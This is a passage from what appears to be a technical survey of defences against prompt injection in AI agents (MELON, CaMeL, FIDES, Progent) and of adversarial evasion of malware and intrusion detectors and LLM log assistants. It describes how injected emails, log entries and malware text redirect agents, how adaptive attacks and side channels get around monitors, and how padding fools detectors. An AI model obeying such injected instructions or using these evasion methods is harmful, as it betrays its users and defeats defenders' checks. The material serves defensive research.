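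The paper's title calls MELON provable. The proof concerns a version that averages the results of $n$ different neutral requests. It shows that the chance of missing an attack falls exponentially as $n$ grows, provided that attacks score above the threshold on average and the errors of the different runs are independent. An attacker can violate both conditions with one injection that behaves differently when the user's request is missing. Nasr and colleagues' search got past MELON in most scenarios.

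### An attack that looks normal and a user who does not

Zhu and colleagues found 66 attacks that evaded MELON. Of these, 73% worked through the agent's reply to the user, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed them because it compares only tool calls. In another 15%, the original run reused information it already had, while the neutral run made a new tool call to get it, so the calls did not match and MELON did not flag the attack.

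MELON would also miss the landlord's email in which a stranger has changed only the account number for the deposit. The payment still depends on the user's request, so the neutral run should not produce one, and no calls would match. A detector that counted payments and messages would also find nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this type, along with injections that supply false facts or disturb the agent's reasoning. MELON did little better than no defence against these attacks, although it stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to another tool.

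Fixed rules can cover some of these cases without a model of normal behaviour. In *AGENTARMOR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) record which data influenced each of an agent's actions and check the record against security rules. They report an attack success rate of 3% on AgentDojo, with a loss of about 1% in usefulness. A rule could forbid payments to an account number that comes from an email, but it would also stop the genuine deposit.

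Legitimate requests can look like attacks. In all nine of MELON's false alarms, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks, because the agent would have followed whatever the page contained. Their argument is fair if strangers can edit the page, but if the list is the user's own, MELON has blocked a legitimate request.

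Past activity is also a poor guide when someone does something for the first time. If a user's assistant has never written to more than five people in a day, asking it to invite 300 guests to her wedding will set off any detector that relies on its past activity. Confirming the request would take her a few seconds, while automatically closing her account could lock her out of her mail in the week she needs it most. Asking for confirmation also helps against a stranger's prompt injection because the question goes to the account's owner, but if a spammer has stolen her password, the spammer may receive it instead.

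## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Asking a user to confirm unusual actions limits what an assistant can do on its own. Defence by design limits everything the assistant does. Designers assume that someone will deceive the model, so they use fixed rules outside it to decide which actions to allow. If a stranger's email tricks the assistant into trying to forward a file, an ordinary program still checks the request against those rules and can block it.

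Fixed rules help most against attackers who can try many times, because a program that rejects messages to unknown addresses will reject the hundredth as well as the first. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred (cited in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

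The approach borrows several ideas from older computer security. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, so an assistant that summarises mail cannot send any. A reference monitor is a small program that checks every action against the rules before the action takes effect. Information-flow labels record where data came from and who may see it, and stay attached when a program copies or combines the data.

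A language model makes a poor reference monitor. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. The final check therefore has to be ordinary code, even if a model helps to write the rules.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, one of the first major systems of this kind, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a working version of the Dual LLM pattern, an earlier proposal to keep the model that makes decisions away from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks her email assistant to send Ben the restaurant address from Anna's last email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

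1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts the address, looks up Ben in the user's contacts and sends him the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line and fetches the email.
3. The second model reads the email and returns the restaurant's address. It has no tools, so it cannot open or send anything.
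4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before sending the message, it checks that the rules allow these values to be used in this way.

Suppose an attacker breaks into Anna's account and plants an instruction to send the user's tax return to an outside address. The instruction never reaches the first model, so its program doesn't open the tax return. The second model may be deceived, but the worst it can do is return something other than the restaurant's address.

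The last check applies when untrusted text would supply an important detail. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL with rules that required values such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. Ben's address passes because it comes from the user's contacts. If the program had taken the recipient from Anna's email, the interpreter would have stopped and asked the user. Each value also carries a list of people who may read it, so the interpreter can refuse to send Ben a figure from a confidential salary file.

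AgentDojo, the suite of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues used, is also the usual test for these systems. Its four settings are an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and the messaging service Slack. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. After each run, a program checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

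According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and developers have to rebuild their agent around the interpreter. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks, tested only a simplified check based on CaMeL because adapting the full system was beyond its scope.

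### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, and relies on labels to keep it safe. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and list the people who may read it. If the people in $S_1$ may read one file and those in $S_2$ another, the agent may send a summary of both to the recipients $R$ only if

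$$R \subseteq S_1 \cap S_2.$$

If Anna and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carl may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted.

An agent that read one stranger's message could then take no important action for the rest of the task, because everything it proposed would depend partly on untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by storing the message in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool without reading the contents. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, for example, the agent has a second model, which has no tools, write the summary into another variable, and then sends the contents of that variable. A stranger who wrote one of the emails can still distort the summary but cannot change who receives it.

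Sometimes the agent has to know what a message contains before it can choose the next step. If a user asks it to schedule any meeting requested in her emails, the second model can answer "Is there a meeting request?" with only yes or no. The agent may read this answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the agent used the variables but not the rules, and none succeeded when the rules were on. However, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

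The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The second column gives the share of tasks that an agent could solve with the same steps whatever the data contained.

| Setting | Tasks with steps independent of the data | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95 | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 90 | 70 | 73 | 41 |
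| Banking | 56 | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack | 57 | 93 | 20 | 48 |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES 50%. Part of this loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the rules block most of these. The rest comes from the model's mistakes with variables, which a better model makes less often. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. CaMeL's smaller loss of seven points came from tests with a newer model, o3, so the two results don't show which design reduces task completion less.

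### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that checks each tool call against a list of rules but doesn't track where the data came from. A rule names a tool and the values it may receive, such as "post a message, but only to Alice". The program blocks any call that no rule allows. Since the rules depend on the task, a language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

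Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes permission to read mail and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the Slack permission to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the attempt.

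The injection could also deceive the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore treats changes that add permissions differently from those that remove them. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ allow. New rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

meaning that they allow nothing the old rules did not. A program called an SMT solver, which can decide such logical questions exactly, makes this comparison. Any other change needs approval, so without approval the agent's permissions can only shrink.

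On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks as before. Progent also reduced the rate on hardened models, from 4.8% to 0.3% on Meta SecAlign and from 6.8% to 0.5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Because it sits between the agent and its tools, developers can add it to an existing agent with a few lines of code. Users can instead route an agent's traffic through Progent without changing the agent, but it then does not cover built-in tools that bypass this route.

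### Attackers who know the rules

These results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from static tests, and adaptive attackers have defeated many other defences that did well in such tests. An adaptive attacker only has to make an injection look harmless to evade a detector. To get past fixed rules, the attacker must either find a harmful action that the rules allow or influence whoever sets the rules.

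Shi and colleagues tried to deceive the model that writes Progent's rules. Two of their attacks told the model to permit the attacker's tools, and a third used an automated tool that searches for effective injections. Although they automatically approved every new permission, the attack success rate rose only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues report that it stayed between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

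In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules, and tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. Their handmade attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised. The table shows the average attack success rate over three runs.

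| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, so it was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that presenting the action as routine made the instruction less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent because the undefended agent resisted every attack there. Excluding those results, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

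Progent also hampered the agent's work far more here than in the original study. Under the standard attack, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better rules, so that fewer tasks fail, but a stronger agent would also be more capable of carrying out an attacker's instructions. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

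Later work has added only a little evidence about adaptive attackers. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines permissions taken from the user's request with a record of where data came from. In a small adaptive search, the attacker failed on all 30 targets that required an action outside the agent's permissions. But the tested version can restore some calls that one of its two checks has blocked, so the full proof doesn't apply to it. *Beyond Instruction Override* tested CaMeL and Progent, but with attacks rewritten to evade a detector, not to get around the rules.

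The largest adaptive test of fixed code is still the one in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, where a program that checked replies let no secrets through. The same attacker extracted every secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they had only their default safeguards. However, finding known secrets in a reply is much simpler than deciding which payments an agent may make. Narisetty and colleagues say they have not tried two kinds of attack on Progent. One uses white-box access to optimise the attack text. The other, which they plan to study next, reaches its goal using only permitted actions, so fixed rules would not block it.

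### The comparison with SQL injection

Supporters of defence by design often point to parameterised queries, which solved SQL injection. The programmer writes the command first and leaves a gap for the user's input, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as data. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that builders of agents should also separate commands from data, because this worked against SQL injection after filters for malicious input had failed.

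This argument assumes that the two attacks have the same cause. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, disagrees in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as complete a fix as SQL injection.

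His objection is a good reason to doubt that training a model to separate instructions from data, or marking the data in its prompt, will fix the problem completely. It is weaker against CaMeL, which puts the separation in ordinary code outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues also accept that the separation is impossible inside the model. David C recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example.

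The argument also depends on an agent being able to choose its commands before it reads the data. A program that looks up a customer's address can always do this, because the command is the same for every name. According to Costa and colleagues, an agent could do this for 95% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but only 56% of its banking tasks. For the rest, it has to read the data to know what to do next. The comparison therefore works well for an assistant that files and forwards mail, but much less well for one that carries out instructions in documents.

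Even where the separation is possible, it protects the command without ensuring that the data is true. A parameterised query will still store a false address. Database users already accept this limit, but it matters more for agents because people use them to read and judge text. The second model in CaMeL or FIDES can still be deceived about what an email means.

A parameterised query also takes a programmer little extra work and does the same job as the unsafe version, while CaMeL uses more computation and completes fewer tasks, which may slow its adoption. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and that it took about a decade of data leaks for safer methods to become normal. He fears that agents will follow the same pattern.

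David C prefers to compare an agent to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into acting for him. He recommends dropping a model's privileges to a person's level while it processes text from that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the job.

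### False answers and permitted actions

An attacker can mislead the user without making the agent do anything unusual. If a stranger's email causes the second model to report wrongly that a meeting has moved to Friday, the user may miss the meeting even though the assistant only wrote the summary she asked for. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks on the text of an answer. Progent does not cover them either.

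Progent also cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different but real hotel, arguing that someone who controls the information could falsify it without prompt injection. That is true of a hotel's own web page, but an attacker who controls only one of many reviews gains much more if the agent follows instructions hidden in the review than by falsifying it.

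The landlord's email, in which a stranger has changed the account number for a deposit, falls between these cases. Progent's rule-writing model may take the false number from the email and permit a payment to it. Tracking where values come from cannot distinguish the false number from the real one, because both arrive by email. However, it lets the program show the user where the number came from when it asks her to confirm the payment.

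*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which sets a coding agent's permissions from the user's request and a list of file names before the agent reads any file. It also gives each helper agent separate permissions, so the one that runs the tests cannot edit the program. With CapScope, planted instructions took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the other arrangements, and the agents completed almost as many repairs. But CapScope checks only the command that starts the tests and cannot control what the project's own code does when the tests run it, and an attacker may have altered that code. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend running such commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer.

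### Leaks through the choice of actions

An agent can leak a secret through a side channel, meaning through what it does rather than the content it sends. Suppose a user asks her assistant to read her medical results and book a specialist if they are bad. The booking contains no words from the results, but anyone who sees it can guess that they were bad.

Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not stop such leaks. It tracks data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Preventing that inference would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something confidential. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL itself. In one, the program's later steps depended on a secret, and in the other, the attacker caused an error that revealed the secret.

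A single choice between two actions reveals at most one bit of information, but an attacker who can make the agent choose repeatedly can collect many bits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Limiting how often an agent may act on the same confidential file would slow such an attack, but it would also interrupt some legitimate work.

### Wrong labels

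A reference monitor can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow an attack if someone has labelled the data wrongly. FIDES and CaMeL trust what the user types. If she pastes a paragraph from a web page into her request, any instructions hidden in it get the same trust as her own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted when a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate actions.

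Choosing labels takes judgement even for a single email. The body is untrusted because anyone can write one. The sender's address can be trusted only if the mail servers check that the message came from there. Developers face similar decisions for every field each tool returns. Progent does not need such labels, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

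### Instructions that the agent should follow

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents to web browsers. An agent follows instructions it finds while working, such as a tool's manual or the steps in the landlord's email, much as a browser constantly downloads and runs other people's code. Browsers do this fairly safely because they track which site each piece of code came from and limit what that code can access. Agents usually have much less information about where an instruction came from, and no reliable sandbox exists for instructions inside a model.

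FIDES can handle some of these tasks by letting untrusted text determine only which action the agent takes from a fixed list. For instance, the second model could classify an email as a request to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward a message. A stranger could still cause the wrong choice but could not add an action to the list. This works only if the developer or the agent can list the sensible actions in advance. An email that asks the user to fill in a form, pay a deposit and collect a key may need steps that are not on the list.

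Progent can add permissions during the task, which suits such an email better, but someone then has to decide whether each new permission is legitimate. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for defence by design. They also cite a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which both Progent and CaMeL blocked too much when tasks were closer to real use.

### Users who approve everything

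Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests tire users, who may then approve them without reading, and that attackers can exploit this. Progent requires fewer confirmations than a system that checks every action with the user. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes to the rules added permissions and so needed approval.

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling these requests. When the first set of rules stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When the program approved every new permission automatically, the rate was 1.0%, and rejecting them all reduced it slightly further. A human reviewer brought it down to 0%. But they assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address, so this result is weak evidence of how well a tired, ordinary user would do.

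The well-known figure of 1.0% comes from the test with automatic approval. Progent guarantees that permissions cannot grow without approval, but this guarantee offers no protection when the program approves everything. The low rate in that test therefore depended partly on the rule-writing model, which rarely proposed a harmful permission even after reading the attacker's text. An attacker who learned to deceive that model reliably could get past Progent whenever the user approved requests without reading them.

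## Security tools that use AI as targets

Limiting permissions works for an assistant that takes actions, but many security tools only classify what they inspect. If a malware detector labels a malicious file harmless, the attacker has already succeeded, even though the detector cannot send or delete anything.

The AI security tools at risk include malware detectors, which examine files; network intrusion detectors, which examine traffic; and language-model assistants, which help analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Attackers write much of what these tools examine. Anyone who writes malware wants it to get past the detector, whereas most people who email the owner of an AI assistant are not trying to deceive the assistant. Network logs record whatever an intruder types into a web address or login form.

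The oldest attack on security tools that use AI is to add harmless content. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trace it back more than twenty years to spammers who padded their messages with words common in legitimate mail. They also describe later research in which added content fooled the phishing-page classifier that Chrome then used, and cut a PDF malware detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

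### Changing numbers and changing programs

A static malware detector examines a file without running it. It extracts features, such as the functions a program uses or the permissions it requests, and a classifier turns them into a score. A feature-space attack changes the feature values directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program or network traffic itself, which must still work afterwards.

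Any set of pixel values is a picture, but nobody can reliably work back from the features a malware detector uses to a program that has them. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that an attacker may therefore find feature values that fool the detector but be unable to build a program that produces them. They add that limits on the size of a change matter little here, because the victim never looks at the code. For example, an attacker can double the size of a ransomware file as long as it still encrypts the victim's disk.

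Suppose some ransomware contains 10 calls to encryption functions and 200 ordinary functions. A detector scores each program by taking the number of encryption calls and subtracting a hundredth of the number of ordinary functions, and it flags any program that scores 5 or more. The ransomware scores 10 − 2 = 8. If a feature-space attacker may change each number by at most 1, the lowest possible score is 9 − 2.01 = 6.99, so the detector is robust to this attack. But a real attacker can add 400 unused functions, which lowers the score to 10 − 6 = 4, and the detector no longer flags the ransomware.

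Another detector ignores ordinary functions and flags every program with at least 10 encryption calls. If the ransomware needs all its encryption calls and the attacker can only add code, no working version evades detection. But a feature-space attack can defeat this detector by changing the call count in the program's feature vector from 10 to 9. Robustness to one type of attack therefore doesn't imply robustness to the other, in either direction.

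### A detector that keeps up with new malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found the same pattern in a detector for Windows malware. The detector turns each program into a picture and classifies it with an image network. To keep up as malware changes, it retrains every month on its older data and 500 newly labelled files. The malware came from a public feed and dated from March to December 2024. Depending on the month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data. The 16,000 harmless files, which had no dates, came from clean Windows installations and common applications.

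The researchers used two attacks:

- PGD, the gradient search used in adversarial training, changed every pixel slightly. It had white-box access and worked only on the pictures, so it never produced a program.
- MalGuise reroutes some of a program's function calls through an added section that contains useless instructions, and the program still works. It needs only the detector's score, which it uses to search for the most effective changes.

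Li and colleagues tested nine configurations: the undefended detector, six versions trained against PGD and two trained against MalGuise. The table shows five of them. The attack success rates are percentages of the malware that all nine detected before the attack. Each rate is averaged over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Training | PGD, up to 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected |
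|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| Against PGD up to 2/255 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| Against PGD up to 8/255 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| Against MalGuise, recent malware only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| Against MalGuise, old and recent malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training against the stronger version of PGD made that attack far less successful but had no clear effect on MalGuise. MalGuise's success rate fell from 12.9% to 10.2%, a smaller change than the usual variation between months. Training against MalGuise more than halved its success rate but gave no protection against PGD.

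The MalGuise results matter more to a company choosing a defence, because only MalGuise produces files that an attacker could send. Training on recent malware alone was clearly better. When training also included the older malware, the detector caught less than half as much unaltered malware, and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76.

MalGuise's low success rate against the undefended detector may be partly due to the choice of attack. Li and colleagues found that MalGuise got more than 90% of files past a different detector, which reads a program's raw bytes. They think the undefended detector, an image network, largely ignores small local changes. An attack designed for image-based detectors might do better.

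One proposed defence is to run two detectors, each hardened against a different attack, and flag a file if either detector does. An attacker would then have to fool both with the same file. But false alarms could add up, so two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files might together flag almost 2%.

### Detectors that padding cannot fool

A monotone classifier never lowers its score when a feature is added or increases. Consider a detector for phone apps with three features. Let $a$ be 1 if the app sends text messages, $b$ be 1 if it hides its icon, and $c$ be 1 if it contains a popular game library, with each 0 otherwise. An ordinary classifier might learn the score

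$$s = 3a + 2b - 4c$$

and flag every app that scores 4 or more. A malicious app that sends texts and hides its icon scores 5. If its author adds the game library, the score falls to 1 and the app gets through. A monotone classifier cannot use the negative weight, so its score might be $3a + 2b$. The malicious app then scores 5 whatever its author adds.

This protection can cause false alarms, because harmless evidence no longer counts in an app's favour. A parental-control app that sends texts, hides its icon and contains the game library would pass the ordinary classifier with a score of 1, but the monotone classifier would flag it.

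The malware author can also remove or rewrite features. If the author leaves the app's icon visible, the app scores 3 and gets through. If the author replaces the text-sending function with an equivalent that the detector doesn't count, the app scores 2.

Gimenez and colleagues state the guarantee in general form. Let $\phi(P)$ be the features of program $P$, $f$ the classifier's score, and $P'$ any version of $P$ that the attacker can make. If the attacker's changes can only raise the features, and $f$ never falls when they rise, then

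$$\phi(P) \le \phi(P') \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P')).$$

A flagged program therefore stays flagged, no matter how many changes the attacker makes. Many common features do not meet the condition. For example, some detectors measure each character's share of a file's readable text, and an attacker can lower one character's share by adding other characters.

### What the guarantee costs

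Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 Windows program features whose values are hard to lower without the source code. They measured ordinary detection by the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Making the detector monotone reduced this figure from 92.3% to 76.2% for a detector built from decision trees, and from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network.

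Eight automated attacks failed to get any of 200 malicious files past the monotone versions. But they also got none past the ordinary neural network and only 1% past the ordinary trees, so most of the robustness in this test came from the choice of features.

On a standard set of several thousand features, many of which an attacker can lower, the monotone trees let through 26.5% of the files and the ordinary ones 25%. Gimenez and colleagues then removed every feature whose value had fallen in a collection of 1,033 attacks. Using the remaining features, an ordinary random forest, which is also built from decision trees, scored 95.2% on ordinary detection, and no attack got past it. This balances detection and robustness much better than the monotone versions did, but it relies on a fixed list of known changes. A new kind of change could lower one of the remaining features, and the random forest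 has no proof that it would withstand this.

The researchers also tried to defend against rewriting. If an attacker replaces one Windows function for creating files with an equivalent one, the count of the old function falls by 1 and the count of the new one rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so a monotone classifier can safely use it. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks, so it protects only against the kinds of substitution in those examples. It scored 93.0% on ordinary detection, and the attacks got 4% of files past it.

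Herzog and colleagues reduced the cost of monotonicity with a detector for Android apps called MalSets. A general text encoder and a small network turn each feature of an app into a list of numbers, which allows MalSets to use features that did not exist when it was trained. For each position in the lists, MalSets keeps only the largest value found among the app's features. If $r(S)$ is the result for the feature set $S$, and an attacker adds the features $o$, then

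$$r(S \cup o) = \max\bigl(r(S), r(o)\bigr) \ge r(S).$$

The last step multiplies these values by weights that cannot be negative, so the score can't fall either. The small network before it has no such constraint, so MalSets loses less accuracy than detectors that require every weight to be positive.

The researchers used 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024, and counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it. They trained each detector on the first year, then updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives F1 scores over the last 30 months. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100.

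| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The strongest attack had white-box access and could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps. It got at least 96% of the detected malware past every ordinary version in the table but none past the monotone versions.

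Whether the guarantee justifies losing a fifth of the F1 score depends on how attackers behave. Herzog and colleagues also simulated attackers who altered every malicious app, while analysts kept labelling the 400 apps per month about which the detector was least certain. When the attackers stopped altering an app as soon as it evaded detection, the ordinary version of MalSets learned from the labels and reached an F1 score of 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. When they kept adding code until the detector classified the app as harmless with too much certainty for an analyst to check it, the ordinary version's score fell to 30.3.

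The attacks in this study are only partly problem-space attacks. The added code came from real apps, but the researchers calculated how it would change the features instead of rebuilding and running each altered app. They allowed only additions, and say that removing malicious features without breaking the malware remains an open problem. Removal is probably harder for criminals who rent malware, since Gimenez and colleagues note that some changes need the source code. Monotonicity also does not prevent data poisoning.

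### Intrusion detectors and impossible traffic

Many network intrusion detectors work on summaries of connections, with features such as the number of packets and total bytes. These features depend on one another. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes must have an average packet size of 500 bytes. A feature-space attack might change the average to 450 without changing the other two numbers, a combination no real connection could produce.

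Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, criticise earlier studies for not explaining how they kept altered traffic valid. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, assume that limiting the change to each feature is enough to keep traffic valid, but changing an average from 500 to 450 could fall within such a limit and still be impossible. Ennaji and colleagues also object to attacks that need unlimited queries, because repeatedly probing an intrusion detector may raise an alarm.

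*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026), the widest recent comparison, has the same weakness. It tested eight adversarial attacks, fifteen detection models and three defences on 6.3 million connection records from several public datasets of ordinary and smart-device traffic. Malicious traffic of twenty kinds made up 18% of the records. That share is probably far higher than on a real network, so the results are of little use for estimating how many alarms would be false. All the adversarial attacks changed the records' features, and the study did not turn the altered records back into packets.

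Alatawi generated the altered records against one neural network and then tried them on the other models. Three of the attacks had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models. The three defences gave very different results:

- Combining several ordinary models left the attack success rate between 52% and 60%, depending on how their answers were combined.
- Training single models on altered records reduced the average rate to 25%.
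- Training a combined model on altered records reduced it to 3%. Seven of the attacks failed completely, and the other succeeded 27% of the time.

The average rate without a defence is 41% in the study's abstract and 56% in its results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 3% figure is also weak evidence of robustness, because the same eight attacks on the same neural network produced both the training and the test records. Another classifier could tell with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, so the attacks evidently leave recognisable traces, and the defended model may have learned these instead of becoming harder to fool. Alatawi limits the claim to these attacks and did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

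### Assistants that read the intruder's words

Language-model assistants summarise logs, explain suspicious code and help sort emails that employees report as phishing. In all these cases the attacker may have written part of the text, so the assistant is open to indirect prompt injection. The defender's system records the text and passes it to the model, so the attacker doesn't need to lure anyone to a web page.

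Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested prompt injection on GPT-4o mini with artificial log entries. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response, and could not use any tools. The injections were of four kinds: direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, text that imitated the structure of the log or a finished verdict, and commands disguised as encoded data. The three tasks, four kinds of injection and four levels of defence made 48 combinations, each with 120 malicious entries.

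The table shows the percentage of malicious entries on which the attack succeeded. The last column averages this over all four kinds of injection and all three tasks.

| Defence | False authority, classification | Imitated structure, summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 96 | 26.6 |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 15 | 75 | 17.3 |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 22 | 27 | 13.2 |
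| Marking and a fixed choice of outputs | 33 | 38 | 11.8 |

Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model has to decide what to mention. A successful injection usually made the summary leave out the attack or play it down, and rarely made it call the entry harmless. A program that checks summaries for an explicit verdict would therefore miss nearly all of these cases. Restricting the model to a fixed set of outputs didn't solve the problem, because a misled model can still pick the wrong one.

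Direct commands never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research had predicted that such commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended assistant. A company that tested its assistant only with this well-known kind of injection would wrongly conclude that it was safe. The study covers only one small model and no real logs. The attackers also couldn't adapt their text to the assistant's replies, so the success rates for defended assistants are probably too low.

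Malware can carry prompt injections too. Analysts use software that turns a compiled program back into readable code, and some now connect it to an AI agent. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates an automated search for text that misleads such an agent about what a program does. The text sits in variables that the program never uses, so adding it doesn't change how the malware works.

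Defences against prompt injections hidden inside program files are new. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) states that no earlier academic work had examined them. According to *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), a detector in one study caught all 20 injections when the AI agent listed the text stored in a program, but only 15 of 24 when it read the reconstructed code. Adaptive attacks got past the detector in 13 of 20 cases.

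Dividing the work among several agents may increase the danger. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites an experiment with GPT-4o in which injections led a single agent to run the attacker's code 2% to 4% of the time, and a system of cooperating agents to do so 72% to 80% of the time. The researchers attributed the higher rate partly to agents seeing only some of the context.

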